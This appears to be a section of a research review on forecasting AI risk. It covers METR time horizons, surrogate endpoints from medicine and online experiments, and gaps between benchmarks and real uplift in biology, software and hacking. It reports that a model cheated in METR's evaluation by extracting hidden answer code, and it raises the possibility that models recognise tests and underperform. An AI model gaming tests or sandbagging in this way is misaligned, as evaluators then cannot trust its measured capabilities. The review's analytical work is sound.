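The right success rate to use for a time horizon depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A 50% rate may be too strict for an attacker who can easily retry, and even 80% is probably too low for an AI system that has to run unattended for weeks without a serious mistake.

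Uncertainty about how long tasks take people matters less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by three and a half to eight months.

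The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data. Witkin worries about the opposite error.

The type of task can matter more than any of these choices. According to METR's note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Even if horizons double every 89 days, a gap that large means a delay of 16 to 19 months. A forecaster who applies the software trend to a danger that depends on this kind of computer use would expect the danger much too soon.

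### Cheating and the 16-hour ceiling

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) describes a higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three results from the same runs:

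| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | Time to a 167-hour horizon, at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 11 months |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours (interval of 13 to 11,400) | 4 months |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Already reached |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may give too low a figure, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors but left METR without data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR would have missed these problems if it had relied on a single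 automated score without human review.

Long tasks were already scarce, with only 5 of the 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Succeeding on three of those five tasks instead of two raises a model's success rate from 40% to 60%, enough to move it across the success threshold. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This limit leaves forecasters unable to tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, though it does not consistently make models look weaker or stronger.

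In September, METR (2026) based its pre-release capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

On November 20, METR extended the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

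These figures allow a rough check of the January rates. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Over that period, starting from 12 hours, the 89-day rate predicts growth to a horizon of about 60 hours, the 131-day rate to 37 hours and the 196-day rate to 25 hours. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the middle prediction. A doubling time of 3.6 months also corresponds to almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. At that pace, models would reach a month-long horizon around April 2027.

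The check can't be precise, because METR changed the tasks and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. These tasks also differ greatly from OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### Does the method guarantee a straight line?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argued that far too much depended on a small number of tasks. Leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its horizon came out at 59 minutes because it failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were hacking contests.

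METR had published its task topics, and many were areas that developers were working to improve anyway, such as cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks, even without meaning to influence the graph.

The post also argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. Its author recovered a similar trend from each model's overall score, without looking at which tasks the model had solved. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks in each of ten ranges, from 1–2 minutes up to 512–1,024 minutes, and a model solves all the tasks up to its horizon and none beyond. Each extra 10 points of score then doubles the horizon:

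- a score of 50% gives a horizon of 32 minutes;
- a score of 60% gives 64 minutes;
- a score of 70% gives 128 minutes.

A steady rise in the score therefore produces exponential growth in the horizon.

A METR employee replied that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend. When he replaced it with a different function, the trend was still exponential, though some of the fits were poor. Another commenter estimated success rates separately around each task length, without fitting an overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. The example above also supports the reply, because it uses no logistic curve.

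The method also does not guarantee steady progress. If scores had stayed at 60% for two years, the line would have flattened. The straight line shows that scores rose at a steady rate and that models generally did worse on longer tasks, and both could have turned out otherwise.

The choice of scale is harder to defend. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Measured in hours, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about three times o3's. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that a year of huge investment had produced a gain of just nine points. One of METR's researchers answered that an assistant with twice the horizon might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2, because each remaining failure takes longer to sort out. A tripled horizon therefore does not show that a model is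 three times as useful or dangerous.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It uses an S-shaped curve to put models and benchmarks on one scale, as Ho and colleagues do, so harder benchmarks can measure models that have saturated easier ones.

According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 130 days at Epoch's rate and every 111 days at OpenAI's.

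The index broadly agrees with METR's graph, but it supports the 131-day rate better than the 89-day one. It also makes Mythos look less exceptional. Marcus noted that the model was not far off the index's trend when METR's graph was causing alarm. However, the index does not independently confirm METR's graph, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had measured. Both measures also rely mainly on tasks that a program can score, so the same bias could affect them.

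Forecasts also depend on which models the forecaster includes. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier estimate was 1.7 times and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos.

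At 130 days per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would take about nine months to grow to a month, or four and a half months if the pace has doubled. But Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to the company catching up with rivals, which would not speed up the frontier. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outside forecasters can't determine for themselves whether the pace has doubled.

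## What other fields know about predicting long-run outcomes from short-run measures

Safety teams care about benchmark scores and time horizons because of harm that may come later, perhaps from a model that nobody has built yet. Doctors, economists and internet companies also often have to decide on a drug, a training scheme or a product change long before they can see its full effect. They rely on a *surrogate*, a short-run measurement used in place of a long-run outcome that they can't observe in time. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In all these fields, some researchers have waited for the long-run outcome, so there is evidence of when surrogates work and when they mislead.

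### Drugs that passed the short-run test

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The researchers first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. A heart monitor showed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them, and the main trial randomly assigned those patients to either that drug or a placebo. So everyone who took a drug in the main trial had already had a good result on the surrogate measure, suppression of the extra beats.

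Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) reported 56 deaths among 730 patients on these drugs over an average of 10 months, compared with 22 among 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heart rhythms killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were meant to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so nobody could have predicted the extra deaths from these other short-run signs. The researchers could not explain why the drugs killed people.

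In the same year as the preliminary report, *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. It has to capture any relationship between the treatment and the outcome, so once a doctor knows a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing the treatment should reveal nothing more about the risk. Two patients with equally steady heartbeats should be equally likely to die, even if only one of them takes the drug. Heartbeat steadiness almost certainly failed this test for encainide and flecainide, since the patients who took them presumably had steadier heartbeats and still died more often.

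### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this kind of failure the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets several of the criteria that statisticians had proposed. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) points out that a strong correlation does not rule out the paradox either.

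The paradox can occur without a hidden side effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how a streaming service could run into it. Suppose a change to the service makes keen viewers watch much more and casual viewers watch slightly less. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Subscribers | Weekly hours, before and after | Share who keep subscribing, before and after |
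|---|---|---|
| 800 keen viewers | 10, then 12 | 99%, then 99% |
| 200 casual viewers | 2, then 1.5 | 70%, then 60% |
| All 1,000 | 8.4, then 9.9 | 93.2%, then 91.2% |

People who watch more are more likely to stay, and the change raises average viewing by 18%. But it loses the company 20 subscribers, because the extra hours come from people who would have stayed anyway. A company that looked only at total hours would adopt the change.

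### The surrogate index

A single short-run measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome. They need two sets of data. The first comes from a new experiment, in which researchers know who received the treatment and what happened to them in the short run. The second is older and covers other people, whose short-run and long-run results are both known, though not whether they had the treatment. The method has three steps:

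1. use the older data to learn how the short-run measures predict the long-run outcome;
2. apply that prediction to each person in the experiment;
3. subtract the average prediction for the untreated people from the average for the treated people.

If S stands for the short-run measures, X for background facts such as age, and Y for the long-run outcome, the surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = the average of Y in the older data among people with S = s and X = x.

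When the researchers assign the treatment at random, the estimated long-run effect is

average of μ(S, X) among treated people − average of μ(S, X) among untreated people.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment and how they would have fared. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The treatment and the outcome are unrelated once the short-run measures and background facts are known. This is Prentice's criterion. In practice, the treatment must work entirely through the short-run measures, and nothing hidden may influence both those measures and the outcome.
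- The short-run measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and in the new experiment. Athey and her co-authors call this comparability.

Suppose a school district tests smaller classes and wants to know their effect on graduation. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 0.2-percentage-point rise. Smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 10. The index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 5 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 4 percentage points, which is correct if all three assumptions hold.

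Now suppose the district paid for the smaller classes by closing sports clubs that had kept some pupils from dropping out, which lowers graduation by 6 points. The true effect is a fall of 2 points, but test scores are unchanged, so the index still predicts a rise of 4. The district can't detect the error from its two data sets, because neither records both treatment and graduation for the same pupil. The third assumption can fail too. Even if the clubs stay open, teachers may now drill pupils on exam questions, so that an extra test point means only half as large a rise in graduation as it did in the older records. Graduation would then rise by 2 points instead of 4.

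Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in four parts of California, with nine years of results. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and the treatment records from the other three places, then tried to recover Riverside's long-run effect. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records gave an estimate close to the true effect. For employment, it also reduced the standard error by 35%. This was a favourable case, because they fitted the index to data from other sites of the same programme in the same state. They accept that people may doubt the second assumption in any single application, and want researchers to build a "library" of indices that have matched long-run results in many studies.

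*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) also used the index to decide which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get a discount. It predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. The resulting plan did about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, and better than one based on simple short-term proxies. But the comparison had low statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

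### What internet companies have found

Internet companies have the most experience with surrogates, because the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year and most experiments last only a few weeks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 past Netflix tests of recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. It compared an index built from the first 14 days with the effect measured over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion in about 95% of cases.

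That figure makes the index look better than it was, because most changes had no clear effect. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched the two-month result about 79% of the time. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of the groups. Given the difference between those shares, the index and the two-month result must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, so the 95% is probably slightly too high.

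The results for successful changes are more informative. The index picked 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the two-month evidence, and that evidence supported 79% of the changes the index picked. For every 100 changes worth launching, Netflix would have launched 65 and missed 35 by using the index, and would also have launched about 17 that the two-month evidence did not support. None of the 17 would have been clearly harmful, since the index never picked a change with a significantly negative two-month effect.

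Zhang and colleagues concluded that short tests were probably still better for Netflix. The company would need to run about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed successes, and shorter tests could free up capacity for far more than that.

The study's design made prediction easier than it would be elsewhere. The "long run" was only two months, and the outcome was an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22% of it. The index also predicted a measure from earlier readings of the same measure.

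*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But the size of an effect often changes. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In a test of how many adverts to play on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

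The experts named three situations in which reversals are more common:

- changes to the signals that a platform uses to judge the quality or relevance of content;
- aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away;
- pricing experiments that suffer from "lead-day bias", a distortion related to how far ahead customers book.

In one test of content quality, Facebook chose a random group of users and removed some of the quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the formula that ranked the posts they saw. After one month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison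 group.

A likely explanation is that clickbait gets clicks immediately, but the trust it erodes takes longer to affect people's behaviour. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people reworded their searches more to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. An engineer who counted searches in the first week could have mistaken the worse results for an improvement.

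The workshop's conclusion that reversals are rare is based on the shared judgement of practitioners, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are also a biased sample, because companies tend to stop a test early when the results are very good or very bad. They therefore have little long-run data on the changes with the largest effects, especially the bad ones.

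Surrogates also stop predicting long-run outcomes when people try to raise them directly. One expert gave the example of a company that knows users active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If a team then sends every user a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but activity on day 60 may not. The experts found that an index works well only for the same kind of experiments as those used to build it. An index built from notification experiments could be very misleading for a change to how posts are ranked, and it can become outdated even for notifications.

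When companies can, they learn the index from past experiments instead of ordinary user records. Suppose a company knows how much each of 50 earlier experiments raised viewing and how each affected subscriptions. It can then estimate how subscriptions respond when a *change to the service* raises viewing, instead of comparing busy people with people who have free time. Few companies have enough long experiments to do this. The workshop paper concludes that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", whether for building a surrogate or for checking one.

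### Benchmark scores as surrogates

None of these studies measured harm from AI, so applying their findings to AI evaluation is an argument by analogy. The table shows one way to match their terms to those of AI evaluation.

| Term | Heart trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Encainide or flecainide | A new model, or a change to an existing one |
| Surrogate | Fewer irregular heartbeats | Scores on automated tests |
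| Outcome | Death | Harm that people cause with the model, or that the model causes by acting on its own |
| Older data | Past patients with known heartbeats and known survival | Past models with known scores and known harm |

The first assumption, that nothing hidden affects both the treatment and the outcome, is hard to defend for a series of models. A more capable model usually arrives with better tools, more users and stronger safeguards, so a rise or fall in cybercrime after its release may have little to do with the model. An uplift study avoids this problem because researchers can randomly assign who gets to use the AI system.

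The second assumption would mean that two models with the same scores are equally dangerous. That can't be true if the tests measure only capability, since models can also differ in propensity, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Abilities that no test covers also change the outcome without changing the surrogate, as the sports clubs did in the school example.

The third assumption is most clearly at risk when a new generation of models arrives. A score of 70% may indicate a certain level of danger in models that learned mostly from general text. The same score may indicate less danger if the next generation practises on tasks that closely resemble the test, or more if it can recognise a test and underperform. A new model may also score higher than any earlier one, and the developer then has to assume that the old relationship holds beyond the range of the older data.

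Running the test more often makes the score more precise but does not correct any of these errors. The workshop experts raised a similar concern about surrogate indices. The confidence intervals for these indices are often much narrower than those from directly measured long-run results, and they leave out error from a faulty assumption.

The theory also does not predict whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Training on test-like tasks tends to make it too high, as the free-time problem does at streaming companies, because the trained model has less broad ability than earlier models with the same scores probably had. Dangers that no test covers make the forecast too low. Chen, Geng and Jia proved a similar result for treatments in general, showing that a treatment can worsen the outcome even when it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome.

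For catastrophic harm, a more basic obstacle is that the older data contain no catastrophes to learn from. Suppose a developer has scores between 10 and 60 for ten earlier models, none of which has contributed to a catastrophe. An index fitted to these data will predict no catastrophic harm at any score, including the 90 that the next model gets. Even if all ten models were equally dangerous, the absence of a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% per model, at 95% confidence. The developer cannot use these data to check whether the third assumption holds.

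A developer can partly get around this by treating the results of uplift studies as an intermediate outcome and checking how benchmark scores relate to them. But uplift is itself a surrogate for attacks. In the heart trial, doctors knew that the drugs suppressed irregular beats and that people with fewer irregular beats lived longer, yet the patients on the drugs died more often.

Less severe harms, such as online fraud or bad medical advice, are common enough to count. Developers could record each model's scores at launch and compare them with the harm reported a year or two later. Over several generations, this would build something like the library that Athey and colleagues recommend. It would have the same gap as the companies' long experiments, because developers restrict or hold back the models that look most dangerous and so never learn what harm those models would have caused. A relationship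 that holds for fraud also might not hold for biological weapons. Doctors faced a similar question after the heart trial, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended its warning to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

The workshop's practical advice is to prefer measures close to the outcome. The experts found it hard to improve on an early reading of the outcome itself, such as using one week of revenue to predict a year of revenue. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably small-scale misuse and near misses involving models already in use, followed by realistic exercises and uplift studies. Multiple-choice benchmarks are further from the outcome. Netflix researchers had a good record of predicting a measure from earlier readings of the same measure, but this is weak evidence that multiple-choice scores can predict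 attacks.

Zhang and colleagues favour short tests because a company that misses 35 of every 100 good ideas can make up the loss by testing more ideas. Another reason for caution in applying Netflix's approach to AI is that a developer that misses dangerous models at the same rate can't make up for them by catching others, because each one it misses may cause harm.

Pressure to use quick measures can also affect what people study. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites earlier evidence that cancer researchers prioritized treatments they could evaluate with short-run outcomes. OpenAI's requirement that a fully tracked risk be measurable could have a similar effect.

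## Do automated scores match what happens with real people and real systems?

Researchers can check an automated score by measuring the same ability with a slower, more expensive method. They have done this in biology, where novices attempted laboratory tasks that models can explain, and in software, where experienced programmers judged code that had already passed automated tests. Cybersecurity has fewer such comparisons.

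### Biology on the screen and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems with laboratory experiments. Each question lists a set of statements, and a person or model has to pick out every true one. Guessing would work about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists and far above the 22% that individual experts averaged. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, so their score probably understates what a virologist could work out in a few days.

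A model's high score does not show how much it would help a novice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the virology test to just ten novices, who scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% with only the internet. The full study added 47 people with technical backgrounds and covered eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

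The novices often did worse with AI than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49%. AI also gave no clear benefit on a long virology task for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which suggests that much of AI's help on other tasks came from finding the right information.

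*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

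The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Before the results were out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the completion rates.

| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' average score on the virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Predicted completion of the laboratory sequence | 12.0% | 27.0% |
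| Actual completion of the laboratory sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but slightly fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without it. There were only nine completions in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

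The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. However, the AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, so AI probably helped people get further, even though few of them finished.

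### Why the laboratory results were worse

The need for manual skill is one likely reason for the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to do something by hand. Novices also struggle to recognise bad answers, which an expert can ignore and follow with a better question. Some participants may have used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did no better.

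*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models also often gave incorrect advice. It reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

A better model might help novices very little if poor manual skill were their only obstacle. But if bad advice stopped many of them, the next generation of models could remove that obstacle within months. The 2025 trial therefore probably underestimates what a novice could do with a 2026 model. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues cannot show by how much, because it uses old conversations rather than a new laboratory trial.

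A large uplift in the laboratory might lead to a smaller rise in actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Software that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automated scores with the judgement of people who have to maintain the code. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a small comparison using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged none of them ready to use.

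Four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of them, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. The most common fault was that the agent had not written adequate tests for its own code. Four is a tiny sample, though. Even if half of all passing solutions were ready to use, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

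In a larger study with better judges (METR, 2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 solutions that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its solutions approved would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

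The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points, but part of that came from the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected many of the human solutions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that automated tests can also be too strict. But METR's maintainers checked a small sample of solutions that had failed the tests and found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 problems. Both findings can be right, because a model may write bad code for a problem whose test is also faulty. In METR's sample, the tests wrongly approved solutions much more often than they wrongly rejected them.

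METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The 24-point gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 60% score can resolve 60% of real software problems without help, but it is weaker evidence about what a model could do with a user willing to guide it.

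The gap also matters less for some risks than for others. Maintainers reject code that is untidy or breaks a project's style rules, but a criminal who needs a program to work once may not care about that. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to solutions that failed to fix the problem or broke other code when forecasting misuse. Tidy code matters more when forecasting how soon AI will automate AI research, because researchers have to build on the code for months.

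### Whether programmers save time

An AI model can write usable code without saving a programmer time, if directing and checking the model takes longer than writing the code would have. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

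METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

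For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to 2 hours each and the other six to 9.5 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35%. If the developer keeps the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

An expensive trial with real people can therefore underestimate the effect of AI while an automated test overestimates it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably deter even more of those who dislike working without AI and be less able to detect a small effect.

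Company records avoid the need to recruit volunteers, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates that researchers' total output at least doubled, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption is doubtful if AI writes longer code for the same job, and a count of merged lines is itself an automated measure that could exaggerate progress.

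### Single hacking tasks and whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on narrow hacking tasks and on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model first completed all 32 steps in April 2026. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity two months earlier.

In an attack this long, small improvements in the success rate at each step greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. With one attempt per step, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 98% of the time would complete them about 52% of the time.

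There is little evidence from trials with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists nine public evaluations of uplift, only one of them a cybersecurity trial. In that trial, Meta gave a hacking challenge to 62 volunteers from inside the company and found no significant benefit from AI. Such trials measure how much a model helps a person, so they don't cover attacks like the one in July 2026, when models broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker.

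That attack is a single case, so it cannot show how large the gap between tests and real systems is. Cybersecurity has no good equivalent of METR's 24-point figure.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers cannot run a laboratory trial for every new model. The Active Site trial, which Hong and his co-authors reported, took a team of four more than a year, one of its organisers writes in a post for METR (2026). Companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The main difference is that a benchmark can be reused, while each trial needs new participants and several more weeks.

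Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. They define uplift, U, as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles performance. Their proposed model has the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where each B is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the weight that best fits the past results. The procedure has three steps:

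1. measure the uplift from several existing models in trials with people;
2. find the weights that best predict those results from the models' benchmark scores;
3. apply the weights to a new model, and run a full trial if the predicted uplift is above a set level.

Developers would also run occasional trials on other models to check the predictions. The proposal would make benchmarks more useful, because developers would learn from experience how much a given score matters for human performance.

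Anthropic's published results can illustrate the calculation. On one virology task, the uplift was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose these models had scored 40%, 60% and 70% on a benchmark. These scores are invented. A straight line through the results, with a constant added, gives approximately

U = 0.45 + 0.022 × score.

This formula would predict an uplift of about 2.4 for a new model that scores 90%, and only about 2.7 for one with a perfect score. It could never predict a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and her co-authors use as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. To predict an effect that large, developers would need benchmarks that strong models have not saturated, or a scale without a maximum score.

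The uplift ratio can have a ceiling too. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic used a fivefold threshold in a trial where people without AI scored 25%. If 100% was the highest possible score, nobody could have reached the threshold, because five times 25% is 125%. The ratio can also be infinite, if nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and her co-authors sensibly treat that as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, but a developer cannot put an infinite value into the regression.

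There are also far too few data for a regression, which could easily show a pattern that is only due to chance. Four of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list have no reported ratio. The other five cover different tasks, such as planning an attack and researching how to create a biological threat. Results for the same model can also vary. Anthropic's trials of bioweapon planning gave an uplift of 2.1 in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 1.5 for that model in a later report.

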